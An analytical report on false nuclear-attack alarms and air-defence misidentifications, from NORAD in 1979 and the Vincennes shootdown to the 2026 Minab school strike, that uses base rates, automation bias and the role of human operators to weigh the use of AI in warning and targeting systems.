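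Suppose a warning system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, and that in quiet times the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000. The chance of a real attack that sets off the alarm is then 0.99 × 0.00001, or 0.0000099 per day. The chance of any alarm, real or false, is 0.0000099 + 0.001 × 0.99999, or about 0.00101. Dividing the first number by the second gives about a 1% chance that an alarm signals a real attack. Over a million such days, there would be about 10 attacks and 1,000 false alarms.

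If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, the numerator becomes 0.0099 and the denominator 0.01089, so an alarm from the same equipment now means a 91% chance of attack. Lowering the alarm threshold makes each alarm weaker evidence of an attack, as the table shows.

| Chance of attack that day | Chance after an alarm, higher threshold | Chance after an alarm, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
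| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 50% |

So alarms are most convincing in a crisis, when forces are on alert and a mistake is most dangerous. An officer who dismisses a warning of a large missile attack on a quiet day will almost always be right. In a crisis he has good reason to believe the warning, but about one alarm in eleven would be false even with the better threshold.

Nobody can measure the chance of an attack on a given day, so leaders have to guess it, and frightened leaders guess high. If they think the chance is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will believe an alarm is 91% likely to signal a real attack, when the right figure is about 9%.

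A crisis can also increase the number of alarming reports. During the Suez crisis, on the night of November 5, 1956, the American military headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and the Russian fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's chronology, which relies on Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* where accounts differ, lists the reports as a coincidence. Several reports in a crisis are weaker evidence than they seem, because nervous staff pay attention to things they would ignore in a normal week.

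### The simulated attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported instead that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, and people still usually tell the story this way. NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure, and in March 1980 its commander, General James Hartinger, still wasn't sure whether to blame a person, a computer or both.

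NORAD had seen the danger of testing on the live system and had asked for a separate computer, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the false alarm, NORAD got a separate $16 million test facility, according to the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

Radar and satellite data helped officers recognize the false alarm. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski a report that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had sent Carter. According to Brown, NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and neither they nor the satellites detected any. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, and the officers on the conference call judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

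By then NORAD had launched ten fighters. The president's airborne command post had taken off too, without the president.

Accounts of the rest conflict. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any American nuclear forces. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews headed for their planes, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that crews of Minuteman nuclear missiles received preliminary launch warnings. The National Security Archive has reported that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown wrote within two weeks and had access to everyone involved, but he was defending his own department. It remains unclear what the missile and bomber crews did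 that night.

Even the date of the most famous detail is uncertain. In Gates's telling, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to June 3, 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits June better because the November screens showed about 1,400 missiles, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November.

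### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next failure began when a 46-cent chip malfunctioned. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

Brown set out the timings for Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On May 28, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command post's showed 9,000, but nobody acted. In the early hours of June 3, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles and, within seconds, 200. Its staff rang NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. In less than two minutes, bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared but later showed 2,020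 intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles from submarines, followed by 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Nobody at the command posts believed this for long, because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between posts. Even so, the alarm lasted over half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as his way of ending the incident and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had declared the warning false. It stayed up for several hours.

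NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration again to find the fault, and on June 6 the false missile warnings recurred. A software patch meant to catch them failed. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their bombers, even though the system had produced false warnings three days earlier, and it took 17 minutes to stand down. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Under the interim instructions that followed, in most conditions he first had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data.

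The chip is a good but perhaps incomplete explanation. Random 2s explain the reports of 2, 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles, but they don't obviously explain the 9,000 on May 28 or the 6 that the Pentagon's screen showed on June 6. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin. The design of the message was also at fault, because the line check looked like an attack report with zeros in it, so a single error could make it report an attack. NORAD changed the format and installed a display that let its staff see what it was sending to the other posts, which they previously could not.

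Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and many more steps were required after starting a bomber's engines before it could be sent to attack. GAO wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Sagan was more worried about what would have happened in worse circumstances, such as a Soviet missile test at the same moment or high tension with Moscow. He also thought officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly.

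The senators are probably right about June 3 itself, when the sensors showed no attack and no one at the command posts took the numbers seriously for long. But Sagan's point still holds. By Bayes' rule, a calm outcome in a fairly calm week is only weak evidence of what would happen in a week when everyone expects war.

Brown also had the opposite worry, that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. This risk is the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. GAO testified in 1985 that false events had continued despite the fixes.

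### Petrov and the five missiles

On September 26, 1983, a newly installed Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched a small salvo of missiles, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Accounts usually put the number at five and say that a satellite mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had only minutes to decide and no radar data to confirm or rule out an attack. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

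The alarm came at a bad time. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that since 1981 the KGB's main objective had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. In 1983, senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use a NATO exercise as cover for such a strike. Soviet leaders with these fears would have assigned a high probability to an attack even before any alarm.

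According to Kania's *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2018), Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve a massive barrage, not a handful of missiles. Suppose only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack after such an alarm in the crisis example then falls from 91% to about 9%.

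Petrov's argument would have failed in November 1979, because engineers had designed that display to look real and it showed the kind of huge attack an officer would expect. American officers could dismiss it because they had working sensors to compare it with, whereas Petrov had to doubt the sensor itself.

Kania thinks another officer might well have trusted the system, with nuclear war as a possible result. It is plausible that another officer would have trusted it, but Kania skips the steps between reporting an attack and launching missiles. Petrov could not launch anything. His superiors would have had to believe the report too, perhaps while the ground radars still showed nothing, and then the political leaders would have had to act on it. We can only guess how likely they were to do so in September 1983, though their fear of a first strike is reason for concern.

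### Norway and Hawaii

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It was bigger than the research rockets Russian crews were used to, and its path looked somewhat like that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on, reportedly for the first time in an alert. Within minutes it became clear that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

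Some accounts rank this among the closest calls because the alarm reached a head of state. Sceptics doubt that Russian commanders took the rocket for an attack, and point out that Yeltsin told the press about the briefcase the next day. Relations with the United States were fairly good at the time, so Russian leaders had little reason to expect an attack. A better threshold would not have helped, because the radar had correctly detected a large rocket; someone needed to pass on the letter announcing the launch.

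A state employee, not a sensor, set off the false missile alert in Hawaii on January 13, 2018. At 8:07 a.m., phones across the state showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "this is not a drill". State officials first said that the employee had picked the wrong item from a menu. Federal investigators later reported that he had mistaken a drill for a real warning, as the Saratoga's crew had, because the recorded drill message included those same words. One person could send the alert alone, and the agency had no correction ready. Military commands knew within minutes that there was no missile, but the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

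The message went to the public, so it could not have started a launch by itself. People believed it partly because North Korea had been testing long-range missiles for months, which made an attack seem more likely.

### AI in early warning

The best argument for using AI in warning systems is that they now produce more data than officers can compare by eye. In June 1980, officers had to notice for themselves that NORAD's numbers matched nothing on the sensor displays. Software that combines satellite, radar and other data could flag such a mismatch at once. It might also recognise a launch sooner, which would give a president more time. A fixed rule would have caught the random 2s without AI. AI would be more useful for problems like Petrov's, such as telling sunlight from a rocket flame.

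*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, warns that developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks because there is no large set of real ones. Sensors have recorded many real missile tests and a vast number of harmless events, so a model could learn what single launches and false signals look like. But it could learn about a mass attack only from simulations, and an enemy planning a surprise attack would try to make it look different from those.

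Training a model on simulations can also hide the base rate, which is how often real attacks occur. Suppose half of the training examples are attacks and the model reports 99% confidence that an attack is under way. Unless someone corrects for the real base rate, that figure is based on a 50% prior chance of attack. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same evidence means about a 0.1% chance of attack, but an officer with only four minutes is unlikely to work that out.

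Mistakes may also be harder to recognise. The 1980 displays were absurd, showing missiles that had already landed and different numbers in every room. An AI system that merges all the sensors into a single assessment could produce one that is wrong but plausible, and if every post receives the same assessment, nobody will see a conflicting screen. Kania recommends keeping several separate ways of checking such a system against reality, partly because an opponent could deliberately fool its image recognition. Officers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An officer in Petrov's position who had watched the system be right for years would have less reason to doubt it, and commanders might decide they need fewer officers on watch.

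The article also gives reasons for less concern. Armed forces test their systems strictly and want them to work, and the difficulty of validating AI has already slowed its adoption by the American military. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation, so it is hard to see why a secure nuclear power would automate its warning systems. People may overrate a new system at first and underrate it as they gain experience with it, so the danger from AI could fall over time.

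I find this convincing for a country that is sure it could retaliate after an attack, and much less so for one that isn't. The article treats this difference as crucial, because the less a state trusts its ability to strike back, the more tempted it will be to take risks with AI for the sake of speed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter partly out of fear that an American strike would kill its leaders. By most accounts, it could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if it detected an attack and headquarters did not answer. A government that frightened would also start from a high estimate of how likely an attack is, so the states most likely to automate their warning systems are also the ones most likely to believe a false alarm.

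Official statements mostly concern who makes the final decision, which leaves open how much of the raw sensor data that person will be able to see. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" seems to cover early warning, but the review was the previous administration's policy. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command in charge of American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI would speed up human decisions but stay under human authority. Late that year, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and the United States was one of the few countries that voted against it. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 covers choosing targets, not missile warning.

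## Operators who fire on the wrong target

An officer who sees a false warning of nuclear attack has to convince several other people before anyone launches a missile, but an air-defence crew can often fire on its own judgment a few minutes after a dot appears on its screen. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired at what turned out to be an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard.

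### How a crew identifies an aircraft

A crew starts with a track, a moving symbol that a computer creates by joining repeated radar echoes from an object. The track has a number, a position, a speed and usually a height, but it includes little information about what the object is. The Vincennes's radar operators, for example, could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Interference between radars can produce tracks of objects that don't exist, and a computer may change a track's number while people are still using the old one.

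The crew then sends a radio signal that makes a transponder aboard the aircraft reply with a code. Militaries call this identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly transponder may be broken or switched off. In 1988, the US Navy treated a reply in "Mode II" as a sign of a military aircraft. Any aircraft could reply in "Mode III", and Iranian military aircraft sometimes did.

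Crews next check the aircraft's flight profile, which includes its height and speed, whether it is climbing or diving, whether it follows an airline route and whether it is using its own radar. Airliners and fighters can have similar profiles. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots, and Iranian F-14 fighters on patrol flew at 350 to 400. Air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, so a crew could infer little from an aircraft's presence on one.

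A crew can also call the aircraft by radio and see whether it answers or turns away. An attacker would probably do neither, but neither would an airline pilot listening to a different frequency. Obeying the crew's instructions can also be dangerous. On June 8, 1988, a British Airways pilot landing at Dubai followed an American warship's instruction to turn and nearly hit another airliner.

Finally, the rules of engagement set when a crew may fire. American captains in the Gulf did not have to wait for someone to shoot first. Their commanders had stressed this after May 1987, when an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Under rules like these, a crew's assumptions about an aircraft it cannot identify matter a great deal. An operator on the Vincennes labelled the airliner "unknown-assumed enemy" as soon as it was over water.

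### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of July 3, Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship went after them and opened fire at 10:13 a.m. Iranian time. *Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, places the ship inside Iranian territorial waters. At 10:17, 27 minutes late, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military.

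Captain Will Rogers and his crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the July 4 weekend. And in the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft or vessels, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But at least 1,775 airline flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week that July, so most aircraft over the Gulf were probably harmless, even though most of those the ships challenged were military.

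The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracked many aircraft at once and recorded its data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could therefore compare the recordings with what the crew reported and remembered. Some of the times are estimates.

| Iranian time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | A new track 47 nautical miles away, with a Mode III code | An operator assumes it is an enemy; another looks for it in the airline schedule |
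| 10:19 | About 4,000 feet, 40 miles away | The ship sends its first warning, on a military frequency |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles away, still only Mode III | The identification supervisor announces a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles away | The ship reports an F-14 to headquarters; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and Rogers raises his hand to acknowledge him |
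| 10:22 | 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | Rogers holds fire at the distance where he had planned to shoot |
| 10:23 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles away | An operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 12,950 feet, 10 miles away | The ship launches two missiles |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. It had been climbing throughout its flight and had never sent a military Mode II code, but the ship reported afterwards that it had shot down an F-14 at 7,800 feet.

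Fogarty had a good explanation for the false code. The identification supervisor was using a separate unit to query transponders, and he selected the airliner's symbol as the plane left Bandar Abbas. The unit's listening area stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds instead of moving with the symbol, and atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The supervisor probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground and attached its code to the airliner. The equipment made this mistake easy to make, and Fogarty recommended a way for the listening area to follow the selected aircraft.

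Nobody has satisfactorily explained the reports of a descent. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who already believe they face an F-14 unconsciously distort the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the operator might have read out the distance, which was falling, instead of the altitude. The ship's large screens could not show altitude, and an operator had to compare successive figures to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

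*Machine Failing* discusses another possibility, that Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and then gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked about 4474 would then have got the wrong aircraft's data. The recordings lend this some support. At 10:22, an operator briefly called up track 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner doing 445 or 450 knots, but it never exceeded about 385. This doesn't show that the wrong track produced the reports of a descent. Memory was also unreliable. One supervisor remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty found was the height of the falling wreck 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

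The operating mode was semi-autonomous, since Rogers turned the firing key himself. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds from learning of the aircraft to deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

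Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought correct information would probably not have changed the outcome, because an aircraft that came from a military airfield, flew towards the ship and ignored warnings would have looked hostile anyway. He added that nobody had ever claimed that Aegis could identify types of aircraft.

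Crowe may be right about what Rogers would have done, but that makes the accident look worse, because it means almost any airliner that left Bandar Abbas for Dubai during that gunfight was in danger, even from a crew that read its screens correctly. The airliner's failure to answer warnings was also poor evidence that it was hostile. An airliner could not be expected to hear the military frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with his climb and two control centres to monitor the civilian emergency frequency.

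The captain of another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, correctly decided that the aircraft was no threat. His ship was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and two men aboard took the aircraft for a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. He considered its path, its lack of radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His job was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not in a gunfight. Still, his judgment shows that the available facts did not have to be read as an attack.

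### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Vincennes crew misunderstood the situation even though their system's data were correct. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers had the opposite problem with the Patriot, a largely automated system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles.

On the night of March 22–23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed the battery's crew a missile symbol coming towards them. The crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no reply. They believed a missile was about to hit their radar, had about a minute to decide, and fired. Both men aboard the Tornado died.

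Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the crew that fired on the Tornado had followed its rules for self-defence. He said there was no single cause and listed the Tornado's failed identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment among several (Caplin, 2004). The equipment had probably lost power, though it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally (FlightGlobal, 2004).

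The UK Ministry of Defence summary of the inquiry puts more of the blame on the Patriot. The computer used generic criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which investigators thought should have been much narrower, given what was known about Iraq's weapons. They also found that the rules of engagement did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

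FlightGlobal reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode". Here the term meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters because its communications equipment had not arrived. The crew still approved the engagement, which makes it semi-autonomous in this report's terms, but they lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft that a proper link would have given them.

On April 2, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The battery's screen had shown an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. When several Patriot radars near each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to create false targets, which *Machine Failing* calls "ghost tracks".

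Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) attributes the launch to confusion over modes. Crews were keeping their launchers on standby to prevent accidental firing. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning that the crew should prepare to shoot. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. This was nominally supervised autonomous operation, but the order removed the last barrier to firing, and the crew had no time to restore it. The officer's mistake resembles the one on the Saratoga in 1992, where people also gave an order without realising what it would set off.

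Between these two shootdowns, on March 25, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. According to *Machine Failing*, these three incidents made up 25% of the 12 Patriot engagements in the war.

That figure is high largely because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, not because the Patriot mistook every fourth aircraft for an enemy. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon and reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. Iraq fired very few missiles. If the computer had mistaken only 1 friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles. If there were also nine real ones, nearly a third of the "missiles" on its screens would have been friendly aircraft.

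The panel also found that the Patriot's IFF had performed poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

### Flight 752 and the F-15s over Kuwait

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its crews expected retaliation. The government denied responsibility for three days.

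Iranian investigators later said that the unit had moved its launcher without realigning it to north. They said this made directions on its screen wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran's airport seemed to be approaching from a different direction. They also said the operator tried to contact his command centre, failed to get through and fired without permission. A Canadian forensic team reported in 2021 that it found no evidence of a planned attack, and it faulted Iran for keeping its airspace open. Outsiders could not question the crew or examine the launcher, so they could not independently confirm that misalignment was the cause.

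If Iran's account is right, the operator correctly read a screen that showed wrong information. He also needed permission to fire, but he treated silence from headquarters as a reason to act on his own.

Less is known about the three American F-15Es that went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on March 2, 2026, during the US war with Iran. All six aircrew ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, which many readers would take to mean ground-launched missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then quoted people familiar with the matter who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles.

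The two versions may not conflict, because a fighter that defends a country's airspace is part of its air defences. But Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that the newspaper's sources were describing initial reports and that Reuters could not verify the story. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* says the pilot was reportedly responding to Iranian drones. A third-hand account in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) adds that Kuwaiti forces declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar, but it doesn't explain why IFF failed to prevent this.

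Neither government appears to have published the findings of an investigation. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congress's research service still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses in September, but the listing doesn't explain why they were shot down. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* connects the accident to automated weapons. If a pilot chose the targets himself, the accident is weak evidence about AI. The magazine makes a better comparison with a US Navy ship that shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Crews facing drones and missiles expect small, fast attackers from any direction, while friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace.

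### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a machine's bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine did not point it out. Researchers often call the opposite error, rejecting a machine's correct advice, algorithm aversion.

The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a false classification from a system the Army had taught them to trust. This looks like a clear case of automation bias, but the word "bias" suggests a quirk in the operators' thinking rather than a result of their training. A crew that does as it was trained may need different training more than reminders to be vigilant.

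The chief air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes could have seen on his console that the airliner was climbing, but he relied on the men calling out reports. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", according to the US Department of Defense investigation. He trusted colleagues whose information seemed to come from the machine and did not check whether it did. This mostly wasn't automation bias, although people often describe it that way. It wasn't quite algorithm aversion either, because he did not weigh the display and reject it.

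In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use advice when identifying aircraft. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Participants could change their answer after seeing advice, which came from a human analyst for some and an AI system for others. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested.

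People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and how the adviser was described also affected their answers.

The sample is large, but the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their identifying aircraft correctly. Few public experiments have tested serving air-defence crews, so how well the curve fits them is unclear. If it does fit, a short introductory course might move soldiers from suspicion to overconfidence without taking them as far as understanding.

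Work with actual Patriot crews supports that worry. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has studied Army air defence for more than 35 years. After the 2003 shootdowns, the laboratory began the Patriot Vigilance Project to examine whether operators were alert and disciplined enough. According to *Machine Failing*, the researchers eventually examined 20 years of the system's development and warned against putting too much blame on operators. *Machine Failing* traces part of the problem to how contractors developed the software.

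In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that automation changes an operator's job without making it easy. Operators who used to track aircraft now watch a machine do it through hours when almost nothing happens, and they must notice the rare moment when the machine is wrong. People are bad at this kind of monitoring. Hawley therefore wants crews to be experts in how the system behaves and where it fails, which they will not learn by repeating standard drills.

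### When a person in the loop helps

Keeping a human in the loop did not prevent any of the accidents above, although governments often promise it as though it would. A person approved or ordered the attack in most of them, and in the F/A-18 case a person's order let the machine fire.

A simple formula shows why. Let *m* be the chance that the machine presents a friendly aircraft as hostile, *a* the chance that the operator then agrees, and *b* the chance that the operator fires at a friendly aircraft that the machine has presented correctly. Then:

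P(firing at a friendly aircraft) = m × a + (1 − m) × b

The first part covers accidents like the loss of the Tornado, and the second covers those like the Vincennes shootdown. Suppose the machine is wrong about 1 friendly aircraft in 10,000, so that without an operator it would fire at 10 in 100,000. The table adds three invented operators.

| Operator | Agrees when the machine is wrong (*a*) | Fires when the machine is right (*b*) | Friendly aircraft fired at, per 100,000 |
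|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and well informed | 10% | 1 in a million | 1.1 |
| Approves nearly everything | 90% | 1 in a million | 9.1 |
| Checks the machine well but makes errors of his own | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 11 |

The careful operator prevents almost nine in ten accidents, while the one who approves nearly everything prevents almost none. The third operator catches most of the machine's mistakes but still slightly increases the number of accidents, because there are so many friendly aircraft that even a small rate of human error cancels the benefit.

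These accidents are not a reason to remove the operator. A fully automatic Patriot would also have shot down the Tornado, and Aegis could not have determined on its own whether Flight 655 was an airliner. It is more useful to ask what makes *a* and *b* small.

People caught the machine's mistake in the false nuclear alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. But their default was to wait, since doing nothing for a few minutes would not by itself launch a weapon or destroy their post. An air-defence crew believes that waiting may kill it, and that belief was reasonable after the attack on the Stark.

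The operator needs enough time to finish a check before firing. Rogers held fire at 20 miles, which Fogarty praised, but he was too busy with the gunboats to use the extra time to examine the aircraft himself. The Tornado's crew might have needed only a short delay. Fogarty noted that the Navy's weapons had a longer range than the sensors used to identify targets, and often reacted faster. A longer-range missile does not help with that unless the crew can also identify targets at longer range.

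Training has to include the mistake that the operator is supposed to catch. The Navy had rated the Vincennes at its highest level of readiness, and the crew had practised picking out attackers among normal air traffic in the Philippines. But the crew had never been in combat, and the officer at one key air-defence console had not completed his qualification for that position. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some drones would fly like airliners close to simulated attackers, so a crew that shot at everything would fail.

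The operator also needs information that does not come from the same source as the mistake. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, takes its title from the concern that a person can be formally in charge without having real control. An operator who sees only the computer's missile symbol has nothing to check it against, so his approval adds little. Several people can have the same problem. Four men on the Vincennes believed the airliner was descending, but Fogarty could not establish that they had reached that belief independently. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the commander in Bahrain, agreed that the ship could fire if warnings failed, but he had no usable live data link and was relying on the crew's claim that they faced an F-14.

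Even a separate source of information helps only if operators can use it quickly. The Vincennes had an airline schedule on board that listed Flight 655, but a sailor checked it and reported no such flight. This was partly because the room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the airliner was late, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

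## AI-assisted targeting built on outdated data

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Like the crew of the Vincennes, the American planners missed correct information that their own side had. An analyst had reportedly marked the building as changed in 2019.

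### The strike and the inquiries

Strong public evidence indicates that American missiles hit the school. The Business Standard's *Visual Investigation* describes satellite images with signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included the school, and a video of a Tomahawk hitting buildings nearby. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military (Livingstone, 2026: *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

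President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, but American officials offered no evidence for this. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's own inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Sources told CBS News that Israel's military was not operating in the area and that American forces had not meant to hit a school (*Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike*).

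Published death tolls range from 156 to more than 180. The highest seems to come from a misunderstanding of Iranian state media's figure of 168 dead, which Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives as 168 children plus 14 teachers. In April, the Minab prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and counts at least 95 wounded. The lower figures are more credible because Iran had little reason to reduce its own toll and Airwars reached nearly the same number by identifying victims.

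The missiles hit the school an hour or two into the war. Amnesty International (2026) cites American officials who said the air strikes began at 9:45 a.m. local time, and a provincial governor who said the school was attacked an hour later. A teacher who survived told Iranian media that the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. The school had started sending children home, but many parents had half an hour or less to fetch them. Two hits on one building so close together suggest that planners had aimed at it, and that the missiles were not strays meant for the base.

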